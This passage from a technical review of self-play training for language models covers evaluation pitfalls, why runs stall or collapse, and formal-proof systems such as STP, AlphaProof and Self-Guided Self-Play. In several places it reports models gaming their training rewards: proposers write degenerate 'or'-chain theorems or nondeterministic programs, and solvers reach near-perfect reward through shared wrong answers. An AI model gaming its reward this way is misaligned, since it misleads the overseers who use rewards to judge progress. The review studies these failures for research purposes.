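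The prompt also affects the comparison, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but score badly if the prompt doesn't show what kind of response the test requires. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt without worked examples, which keeps the comparison simple but handicaps the base model. Du and colleagues found that a few worked examples raised one base model's score on school mathematics from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples closed only about a third of the gap between the two models.

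*Contamination*, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, makes old benchmarks harder to interpret. AIME 2024 took place months before Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models, so their pretraining text could have included its solutions. A base model that has partly memorized a solution may reproduce it once in several hundred attempts. The problem then counts as solvable by the base model under pass@k, so solving it after training doesn't count as a gain. Newly generated puzzles avoid this, but success on them may not carry over to ordinary mathematics.

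A finite number of attempts also can't prove that training has destroyed an ability. If a trained model fails a problem 256 times, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Yue and colleagues' models may still solve the problems they "lost", but less often, just as some of the problems that other models "gained" were ones their bases already solved occasionally. Reporting how often each model solves each problem would show these changes more clearly than counting problems as solved or unsolved.

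Another danger is that the model learns a wrong rule that gives right answers on the test. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted a misreading in a small model, so that it treated "at most 7" as "less than 7". They ran a self-play loop in which a copy of the model without the misreading supplied the answers. Asked how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 7, 9 are at most 7, the model with the misreading would answer two, and the loop trained it to give the correct answer, three, more often. Across four runs, its accuracy on such questions rose from at most 5% to between 23% and 58%.

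But the model made more and more mistakes on lists that did not contain the limit. For 3, 5, 9, where the answer is two, it would also count the 9. By the third round, it was overcounting in 18% to 38% of its attempts at such lists. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks that the planted proposers wrote used lists without the limit, so the loop almost never corrected the new mistake. A pass@k test that used only lists containing the limit would have shown only the improvement. Chauhan and colleagues found the problem because they also tested lists without the limit, on which the old misreading had given the right answer.

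## Why self-play runs stall and decline

Self-play runs tend to improve for a few rounds and then stop, and some go on to lose much of what they gained. If the cause is the training procedure and not a limit set by the base model, fixing the procedure should take the same model further. Experiments that change one part of the self-play loop at a time mostly point to faults in the procedure: broken problems, wrong answers that the model's repeated attempts agree on, and new questions that repeat old ones. A shortage of problems the model can still learn from may be harder to fix.

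### The plateau in Tool-R0

For their main Tool-R0 result, Acikgoz and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights through three rounds of self-play. Its reported average score on five tool-calling benchmarks rose from 24.85 to 47.84, although the five final scores they list average 47.29. They also trained copies of the same model on existing curated datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples, and these copies averaged between 43.60 and 46.06.

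In each round, the proposer trains first and then writes 10,000 candidate tasks, and the solver trains on 2,000 of them. The proposer's difficulty reward depends on p, the share of the solver's eight attempts that match the proposer's own answer:

$$r_{\text{diff}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.25 \le p \le 0.75 \\ e^{-d^2/(2 \times 0.12^2)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

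Here d is the distance from p to the nearer edge of the band, so a task earns 0.58 for one or seven successes and 0.11 for eight.

Acikgoz and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 24.85 |
| Proposer and solver share weights | 30.42 |
| Proposer writes tasks but is not trained | 41.65 |
| No difficulty reward | 43.54 |
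| Difficulty reward of 1 inside the band and 0 outside | 44.10 |
| Full system | 47.84 |

An untrained proposer still gave about three quarters of the gain, much as in Absolute Zero. Sharing weights between the proposer and the solver did far more harm than leaving the proposer untrained. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates, because the proposer has to explore while the solver has to be precise. They conclude that separate weights are essential for this kind of task. Absolute Zero improves with shared weights, so the conflict may depend on the task or on how the two roles take turns.

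The 3B model kept improving through the five-round runs, while the smaller models stalled after about the third round. But it had gained much less than they had. After three rounds, its score had risen from 43.97 to 48.50, less than a point above the 1.5B model's.

When Acikgoz and colleagues fine-tuned the model from the third round of self-play on one of the curated datasets, it did better than with self-play or fine-tuning alone, so its size had not caused the plateau. A lack of knowledge might have caused it, as they suggest, since the curated examples also introduced unfamiliar tools. But the way the loop selects tasks could also produce a plateau. The loop keeps a task only if the solver's answers consistently match the proposer's, which removes many wrong answer keys but also removes tasks that the solver cannot yet do.

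### Fifteen rounds

Five rounds are too few to show what happens after a plateau. Wang and colleagues ran a loop for 15 rounds on the MATH mathematics dataset with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained. They call the loop R-Zero, but their appendix describes their own simplified version, which checks answers against the correct ones and leaves out problem selection. At several points, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems.

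| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 42.99 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

Sharpening alone would not explain this decline, because the model got worse on a single attempt as well as on eight. False agreement cannot be the cause either, because the loop used true answers. Wang and colleagues blame repeated training on the model's own most probable solutions, which makes its other correct solutions rarer. This explains the loss of variety better than the loss of accuracy.

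The scores are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, the same base model, picking the most probable token at each step, scores 68% on MATH before any self-play. Either the 15-round run used a much harsher test, perhaps because of how it matched answers, or the loop had already damaged the model by round 2.

Wang and colleagues also ran five published methods for 15 rounds. Two of them, STaR and SPIN, are older. STaR trains a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer, and SPIN trains a model to prefer reference answers to its own. The last column shows each run's score when Wang and colleagues' stopping rule would have ended it.

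| Method | Best score (round) | Score at round 15 | Score at the stopping point (round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 42.99 (4) | 28.93 | 42.99 (4) |
| STaR | 45.43 (9) | 36.37 | 44.87 (6) |
| SPIN | 47.55 (7) | 37.41 | 46.61 (6) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27 (9) | 41.58 | 47.22 (7) |
| R-Zero | 48.74 (9) | 44.32 | 47.86 (8) |
| R-Diverse | 49.91 (8) | 45.47 | 48.36 (7) |

Every method declined, including Absolute Zero, which uses Python to check its answers. The bare loop's performance also rose and then fell when a Llama model replaced Qwen, and when programming problems replaced mathematics.

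### A warning sign that needs no answer key

The stopping rule relies on a measure that Wang and colleagues call *learnable information gain*. After each round, they train a small separate model, with 160 million weights, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the text of the next round. If ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model, and D_t is the text of round t, the gain is

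$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

Suppose the small model needs 1.2 bits per token to encode the old round's text and 1.5 to encode the new round's. The gain is 0.3 bits per token, so the new round contains patterns the old one lacked. If the two rounds have the same mix of text, the gain is zero. The rule stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

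In all six runs, the gain fell below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by the rule gave an average score of 46.32, compared with 39.01 at round 15 and 47.15 at each run's best round. Using accuracy on held-out problems to decide when to stop did slightly better, at 47.01, but requires problems with known answers. Wang and colleagues also say the measure gave six rounds' warning of the bare loop's decline. They date that decline to round 9, but accuracy had already fallen 4.7 points from its peak by round 8.

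The measure's name overstates what it detects, which is only that text differs from the last round's. Random nonsense would score highly. The measure would also fall to zero if every round brought new problems of the same general kind, even though a model can learn from such problems for a long time. In these runs, the models kept improving for at least one round after the warning. A gain near zero is therefore a useful sign that a loop has begun to repeat itself, but it can't show that the base model has reached its limit.

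### Broken problems and false agreement

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the choice of which problems enter training from how the loop rewards the model for working on them. Other studies tend to change both together. They used Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a program's output. As in Absolute Zero, a filter rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs.

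The solver received a reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver did badly, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. A repeat of the experiment used a toy language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The table shows test accuracy, which started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language.

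| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Toy language, filter on | Toy language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Claimed output | True output | not run | 0.006 | not run | 0.58 |

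When the filter was on, even a solver that never saw true outputs did almost as well as one trained on them. Every Python run collapsed without the filter. In the runs where the solver's reward depended on true outputs, the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output changes from one execution to the next, for example with the order in which Python prints a set. Predicting such an output correctly is partly luck, so the solver learns very little from the reward.

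Solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed in a different way. As with majority voting, a common wrong answer replaced the right one. Once all 16 attempts at a problem give the same wrong answer, every advantage is zero, so the reward cannot move the model away from that answer. In both unfiltered Python runs of this kind, the solver's reward rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps while its accuracy fell to almost zero.

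The filter never gives the solver a correct answer, so it probably helps by making agreement between attempts a better sign of correctness. When a program has one definite output, correct attempts all match and wrong ones usually differ from each other, so rewarding agreement mostly rewards correct answers. A program that crashes or changes its output has no correct answer for the attempts to agree on.

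Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without a filter. This holds for their Python runs but not for the toy language, where solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. They also describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox", in which solvers rewarded for agreement in the unfiltered Python runs collapsed sooner if the proposer was judged by true outputs. They think such a proposer writes cleaner programs, which lead the solver to false agreement faster. But the filtered runs contained only clean programs and did not collapse, and in the toy language, solvers rewarded for agreement ended with higher accuracy when the proposer was judged by true outputs.

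Letting a small share of failing programs through the filter did damage that was easy to miss. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.004, but an average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value.

These failures can be fixed, and the fix takes little effort wherever a program can recognise a broken problem. It brings in outside information, because it uses Python to filter the problems. Careful filtering may not be the only reason these loops were stable. Pu and colleagues trained the same base model as Wang and colleagues, but at a tenth of the learning rate, and large updates could explain some of the decline in the 15-round runs.

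### Training on the model's own verdicts

Valid problems can still have wrong answer keys. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), an ICML conference paper, measured how much harm this does. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights", B must be lying, because otherwise A would be a knight telling a lie. So B is a knave, and A, who told the truth about B, is a knight. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes the puzzle harder.

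In this loop, which has no proposer, the model gets puzzles without answers, writes eight solutions to each, and judges every solution 16 times. Training then teaches it to prefer solutions it mostly accepted over those it mostly rejected. When Google's Gemma 3 4B trained on puzzles about two or three people, its accuracy on puzzles about two to eight people rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third.

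The third round looks like a plateau. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for accepting a solution, and only one produced even a small gain, while the other three lowered the score. When they used the true answers in the third round, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. The same model could therefore still improve on the same puzzles, and its own marking was holding the loop back.

Tests of that marking show why. The 4B model accepted 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones. It judged better after one round of training, accepting 31 right and 9 wrong solutions, but still rejected more than a third of the right ones. A 1B model accepted 16 right and 15 wrong solutions, hardly better than picking at random, and self-training raised its accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

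Larger models can do much better if they criticize their solutions and use the criticism to revise them. The loop then trains the model to prefer the revision it accepts over the version it rejected. This method raised the 12B model from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost level with the 53.6% it reached after one round of training on true answers. A second round of true answers, on puzzles with more people, raised the 4B model from 46.6% to 53.3%, so the 12B model might also exceed 53.6% with a second round. Revision can also introduce errors. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 but spoiled 12.

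Three rounds of self-training barely changed the 4B model's pass@32, raising it from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence of sharpening. They do not report pass@32 for the model trained on true answers, so better marking might have made more puzzles solvable.

Loops that mark their own work can avoid false agreement. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a loop that starts with a small share of the problems labelled. The labels it produced for the remaining problems grew more accurate over three rounds.

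### Questions that only look new

Even with good answers, a solver learns little from the same problem in different words. R-Zero tries to prevent repetition through the proposer's reward. The solver answers each question several times, and s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is

$$\min(s,\, 1-s) - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of similar questions in the batch}}{\text{size of the batch}}$$

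The first term is highest when half of the attempts agree, which may mean the question is moderately difficult or ambiguous. In the second term, "similar" means sharing sequences of words, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) identifies two ways the proposer can avoid the penalty. It can repeat a question from an earlier round, because the penalty covers only the current batch. It can also put the same calculation in a different story, so that few of the words match. For example, "Ten chickens and rabbits have 28 legs; how many are rabbits?" needs the same calculation as a question about ten motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels.

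In R-Zero, the share of questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to one from an earlier round rose from 71% to 84%, even though a falling repetition penalty during training suggested growing variety. The 4B model's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the base model's 42.6. An 8B model lost less than two points from its peak and stayed well above its base.

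R-Diverse changes what counts as a repeated question. It translates each question into a short program, replacing details such as chickens or cars with neutral names, and compares the programs. It also keeps a memory of questions from earlier rounds, penalises new questions that resemble them, and mixes old problems into the solver's training. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the 4B model was still improving in the fifth round, when it scored 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the program comparison. A separate 7B programming model translates the questions, so the loop gets some outside help.

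Five rounds were too few to show whether the repair would last. In the 15-round runs by Wang and colleagues, R-Diverse had the highest peak of the six methods, but it peaked a round earlier than R-Zero and then fell by about as much. More varied questions seem to raise a model's peak but not to prevent a later decline.

Some loss of variety comes from a software fault. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studied models that train repeatedly on their own text. In a popular program for running language models, fixing the random seed gives every request in a batch the same random draws, and the same draws return in each generation. The draws therefore keep favoring the same phrases, and training makes those phrases even more probable. After three generations, giving each request its own seed restored most of one small model's variety, but a single phrase still opened 46% of its samples. Without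 the repeated draws, models drifted much more slowly, although three of the five became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high.

Outside examples don't necessarily restore variety either. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) tests a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a worked example. The trained models gave very similar answers no matter how varied the examples were, which suggests that the training method was reducing the variety.

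### When useful problems run out

A loop with valid problems, correct answers and no repeats could still run out of problems at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues saw signs of this in their stable runs. For about the first 160 steps, the proposer contributed new problems and the solver learned quickly. The loop then reused old problems, and the solver learned more slowly until about step 440, when it stagnated. By the end, less than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training pool, or roughly one of the 128 proposed at each step.

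Loosening the filter did not help because too few proposals suited the solver's current level. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to invent problems, and suggest a better curriculum or occasional outside tasks. Their reward may also contribute. It equals 1 minus the solver's accuracy, so it is highest for problems the solver always gets wrong. Absolute Zero and Tool-R0 give no reward for such problems, but Pu and colleagues did not test whether this alternative would raise the ceiling. Long runs with the proof checker Lean have also stalled after the proposer learned to exploit its reward.

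Li and colleagues found some evidence that R-Diverse had not run out of useful problems by its fifth round. They collected 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o to supply the answers. The base model solved 47.5% of the first round's questions and 39.0% of the fifth's, so the questions had become harder. The final solver solved 60.5% and 50.5%. It was still learning, and it still failed about half of the newest questions on a single attempt. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that handle images, likewise reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round.

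The 15-round comparison gives more support to the idea of a ceiling. The five published methods get their problems and answers from very different sources, yet their best scores all lie between 45.4 and 49.9. The 4B base model they share may largely determine how far they can improve, though their shared training settings could also explain the similar scores. The ceiling cannot be a fixed property of the weights, because Wang and colleagues gained another 2.1 points on average from a stopped loop by adding outside questions, which the model answered itself. The ceiling may come from the limited range of questions a proposer can generate when it has the same knowledge as the solver.

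Outside mathematics and programming, the shortage could come much sooner. Yu and colleagues point out that a proposer of writing tasks, for example, has no success rate to aim for, so its tasks may swing between trivial and impossible. They expect it to produce mostly neat, familiar tasks and few of the rarer ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. A developer could ask for more metaphors, but that would be direction from outside.

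## Long self-play runs with a formal proof checker

Formal mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to sustain self-play, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs and the supply of statements to prove is unlimited. If self-play stalls even here, the cause can't be wrong answer keys.

### What Lean checks

Lean, the checker that most of these systems use, is a programming language in which theorems and proofs are both code. A prover builds a proof by applying *tactics*, small programs that each advance the argument by a step. To prove that some prime is larger than n, for example, one tactic might introduce p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This leaves two goals, to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. Once no goals remain, a core program called the kernel verifies the complete argument from the axioms to the conclusion.

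The proof checker rules out the rewards for wrong or meaningless answers that ruined the unfiltered Python loops. A solver that tries to prove a false statement earns no reward. But a failed attempt doesn't show whether the statement is false or just too hard to prove. One remedy is to have the solver also try to prove the statement's negation.

Lean also can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Many formal problem sets come from models that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, and the models make mistakes. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, checked by hand 20 translated statements that their system had failed to prove. Sixteen were faithful translations, but only seven were provable, partly because some of the original problems left out assumptions. A mistake can also make a theorem too easy. If its premises contradict each other, anything follows from them, so Lean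 will accept a proof that any number above 3 and below 2 equals 17.

Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, so a proposer needs some other guidance on what to propose. The main systems differ largely in where that guidance comes from.

### From bare axioms to a million human problems

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Minimo, which had the least to start from. Its network began with random weights and received only the axioms of one subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). Grammar rules kept every conjecture well formed, and a tree search looked for proofs. At first the search proved only 10% to 20% of the conjectures, so the system also trained on failed searches. If it tried to prove 2 + 1 = 0 and derived 2 + 1 = 3 on the way, it kept the true statement and its proof as a training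 example. Without this step, the system reverted to proposing easy conjectures.

After five rounds of 200 conjectures each, Minimo had also improved at proving human-written theorems it had never practised. It could prove four of 35 theorems from a logic textbook only after the last round. Its first network did little better than random search, so these gains can't have come from human text. But they were modest, since the longest proofs it found had 11 steps, and a blind search would eventually reach proofs that short.

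Minimo could not reuse theorems it had proved, so it mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, where e is the identity element, the last round's hardest conjecture was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The proof takes nine steps from the axioms, but the conclusion simplifies to e = e.

STP (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts from a pretrained model and about 89,000 translated problems without proofs. Its proposer receives a theorem that the solver has proved, the proof, and a lemma from the proof, and writes a variant of the theorem. For example, it turned 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 into 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ. The system trains the proposer on conjectures that the solver proved in one to eight of 32 attempts. It drops conjectures whose proofs are short relative to their statements, and favours those that resemble the problems still unproved.

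Practice problems of this kind give the solver much more to learn from. At one stage of a run with Isabelle, another proof checker, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining unproved problems succeeded, while the solver proved at least 47% of the conjectures. In 48 rounds with Lean, STP proved 28.5% of the problem set, compared with the previous best of 13.2% from a different model. The proposer still tended to repeat itself, and *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that its conjectures clustered on certain topics even when the starting theorems were varied.

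AlphaProof depends far more on human-written problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain that mathematics has no single starting position from which self-play could reach all the others. They therefore used a model to translate about a million human-written problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even mistranslated problems gave it useful practice.

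For especially hard problems, AlphaProof runs a second training loop, in which a language model writes simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem and AlphaProof trains on those. On two competition benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over a search that used 12 hours of one chip's time per problem, though it used hundreds of times as much computing. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. AI models have since solved famous open problems, but we can't tell from a proof alone which part of a model's training made it possible.

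### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ask how many of a fixed set of hard theorems a self-play loop can prove over a long run. They think earlier loops stalled because the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate. Over time, the proposer learns to earn that reward with artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

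Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, a *guide* that scores the proposer's work. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with seven billion weights that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. The solver and proposer then learn separately, while the guide stays fixed. Each round has three steps:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one related theorem that should be easier.
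2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The system trains the solver on its correct proofs, leaving out any theorem that it proved in more than half of its attempts, and trains the proposer on its reward.

The proposer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the guide's score, which the system then rescales within each batch:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

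If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the difficulty score is

$$R_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch} \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The guide rates how relevant the new theorem is to its target (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4) and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1). Its score is

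$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr)$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 always gives zero.

Suppose the solver proves a lemma in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundant premises. Its reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A long string of loosely related "or" clauses that the solver proves in one of eight attempts gets 0.875 × 0 = 0. On difficulty alone, the second problem would have scored higher. The rubric is more lenient about relevance. A clean, simple theorem unrelated to the target (relevance 1) still gets 4 of the guide's 8 possible points.

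### Two hundred rounds

Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of the 3,323 targets that the solver had proved at least once over the run. They compared SGS with the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that practised only on the targets, and fitted curves to estimate where each would level off. They estimated that SGS would level off at 67.1%, which they describe as 7% higher than reinforcement learning alone. If they mean percentage points, the estimate for reinforcement learning was about 60%. SGS passed the estimated limit for reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds.

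After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 does in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven, because the small model makes 1,600 attempts at every target over those rounds and a single success counts. It overtook the large model after 6.3 million generations, while four attempts at each target take only about 13,000. The result shows that long training can make up for a smaller model on a chosen set of problems, but not that the 7B model became the better prover. Other training methods have also let small provers beat this large one. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports an 8B model that does so on miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school-level theorems.

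When SGS was run without its guide, the proposer's problems degenerated after about four million generations. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times as long as the targets' conclusions on average. Such a problem probably gets a good difficulty score because the solver needs to prove only one of the alternatives but has to find the right one. Compared with full SGS, this version produced many more problems that the solver could prove but solved fewer targets.

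This collapse hurt performance surprisingly little. The estimated ceiling without the guide was 65.5%, 1.6 points below the full system's. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, estimates for the full system had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The full system was ahead throughout the run, so the guide probably does help, but it can account for only a small part of the system's lead over reinforcement learning.

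Showing the proposer the unsolved targets made much more difference. When Bailey and colleagues instead asked it for interesting theorems from any area of mathematics, and also removed the guide, SGS did no better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The proposer still wrote many difficult problems, but practising them did not help the solver with the targets. It may have taught the solver something else, which this test would not detect.

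A proposer that saw the targets but never learned also beat reinforcement learning, though by a smaller margin. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem this proposer wrote and ran out of useful practice. The solver can also deprive the proposer of reward. With CISPO, a method that compares attempts in groups as GRPO does, the solver's attempts became so alike that it solved most problems either every time or never, which earned the proposer almost nothing. The estimated ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO and no practice problems.

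Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that the solver proved. The closer the solver came to proving a target, the more often the proposer's related theorems were at a useful level for training. This fits the stepping-stone mechanism in Chen and Li's theorem graph, but a solver that was improving for any other reason would also start to prove a theorem's easier relatives before the theorem itself. In one example that looks like a real stepping stone, the target was about the sides of a triangle, and the proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is one of the cases that a proof of the target has to cover.

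### The same number of attempts without training

Outperforming reinforcement learning does not show that SGS went beyond its base model, because in Yue and colleagues' tests, base models often overtook RL-trained ones when given enough attempts. The fairest comparison is to give the base model as many attempts as SGS used, without training it. Bailey and colleagues ran this baseline, which they call parallel sampling, and report that SGS outperforms it. They show the baseline only as a curve on a plot and do not state its solve rate or estimate its ceiling.

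Even a clear lead over sampling would mean only that SGS had proved theorems that the base model proves very rarely, and perhaps some that it could never prove in practice. If the base model spent 6.3 million attempts on the targets alone, each target would get about 1,900. The model would then have about an 85% chance of proving a theorem that it proves once in 1,000 attempts on average, but only a 17% chance of proving one that it proves once in 10,000.

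Bailey and colleagues give a number only for a related comparison. The reinforcement-learning run left 1,346 targets unproved after four million generations, and SGS had proved almost 10% of those after eight million. This overstates the difference between the methods, because SGS had twice as many generations and the comparison includes only theorems that one reinforcement-learning run failed to prove. A second reinforcement-learning run would probably have proved some of them too.

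STP's results are more informative because Dong and Ma compare models at several numbers of attempts on miniF2F theorems outside the training set. STP's base model is DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which DeepSeek also used to train a version with reinforcement learning. STP's main run included practice on miniF2F's separate validation set, so the table also includes a run without it. Each score is the percentage of theorems the model proved at least once.

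| Attempts per theorem | Base model | Reinforcement learning | STP without validation set | STP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| 3,200 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 65.0 |
| 25,600 | not given | 58.4 | not given | 67.6 |
| 102,400 | not given | 60.2 | not given | not given |

STP's lead over its base model grew slightly between 128 and 3,200 attempts, from 10.8 points to 11.7, and from 6.8 to 7.8 in the run without the validation set. In Yue and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the trained model's lead had usually disappeared within a few hundred attempts. With 128 attempts, STP proved more theorems than the reinforcement-learning model did with 102,400. Using Lean removes one objection to tests with many attempts, because a model can't get credit for a proof by guessing the final answer.

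This is some of the best evidence that self-play can make a model solve problems that its base would not solve with a practical amount of sampling. But it does not isolate the effect of self-play, because STP's training data also included human proofs from Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. For its final model, STP retrained the base on the proofs it had collected. Including the proofs of its own conjectures raised scores at 128 attempts by only two or three points. The conjectures may have contributed more indirectly, by helping the solver find proofs of the human problems during the run.

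AlphaProof's results support the same conclusion, although it learned mainly from translated human problems. After training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search.

### What SGS took from outside

SGS is among the longest-running self-play experiments with language models, and it received outside help at almost every stage:

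- The targets came from a collection of human mathematics problems that a model had translated into Lean. Two other provers removed easy theorems, and one of them also removed theorems whose opposite it could prove. GPT-5 mini then rejected about a third of a random sample of 5,000 as unprovable.
- DeepSeek had already trained the base model with large-scale reinforcement learning on Lean.
- The base model wrote its reviews in the right format only 54.7% of the time when it acted as the guide. Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 reviews by GPT-4.1 mini, which raised this to more than 99%. The aim was to teach the format, but the reviews may also have passed on some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.
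- The guide's standards came from people. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the problems that the proposer wrote, and revised the guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found.

The guide's judgement of what makes a good practice problem therefore came partly from outside the model. SGS is one of the loops with target problems and a checker, and it isn't evidence that self-play works without external data. The targets seem to have been the most valuable of these inputs, since the loop did no better than reinforcement learning when the proposer couldn't see them.

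But the solver still had to find proofs of the targets by computation, which is consistent with the case for self-play. The outside sources supplied a direction and a standard of quality, but no proofs of the targets during the run. Lean checked the solver's proofs.

Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest theorems, because the kind of problem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on the loop's history, giving high scores to practice problems that soon led to a proof of their target. The human contribution might then shrink, because the guide would learn from past results which problems are useful, but people would still choose the targets.

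## Teaching a model facts it never saw

A solver can find proofs by computation, but arbitrary facts, such as the name of a library function, have to come from outside. A model that receives these facts still has to store them in its weights, and practice may help it do so.

### A library with nonsense names

*SE-BENCH* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models absorb such facts. It renames 268 functions from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. For example, numpy.mean, which computes an average, becomes zwc.kocito. The benchmark also rewrites the documentation to match and blocks shortcuts that would let a model reach the functions under their old names. A solution counts only if it passes every test case, uses the renamed library and never imports NumPy.

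The tasks are easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those that three other models could each solve with ordinary NumPy. Each of the 718 training tasks needs one function and comes with the relevant documentation. The test has 259 new single-function tasks and 440 that combine at least three functions, all without documentation.

Before any training, Qwen3-8B solved none of the test tasks in 64 attempts at each. With the documentation in its prompt, it solved 85.3% of the single-function tasks at least once. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the model used familiar function names. It often wrote zwc.mean even though the prompt contained the correct name.

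The table shows the same model's scores without documentation after different kinds of training. Supervised training here means raising the probability of every token in a correct solution. Each score is an average over five attempts, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 85.3%, for which the model was allowed 64 attempts.

| Training | One function (%) | Several functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
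| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, documentation kept | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, documentation removed | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, documentation kept | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, documentation removed | 39.6 | 11.6 |
| Supervised, documentation removed, then reinforcement learning | 54.4 | 17.9 |
| Supervised on self-written tasks, documentation removed | 22.5 | 8.7 |

In both supervised versions that used the supplied tasks, the model first wrote its solutions with the documentation in its prompt. The versions differed only in the prompt paired with those solutions during training. If that prompt still contains the documentation, the model can predict "kocito" by copying it, so the update stores very little. Without the documentation, training can make "kocito" more probable only by changing the weights so that they link the name to averages.

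The second version, trained without the documentation, still did better when Yuan and colleagues gave both models the documentation during the test, which should have favoured the model trained with it. This suggests that the second version's advantage didn't come only from training prompts that looked like the test prompts.

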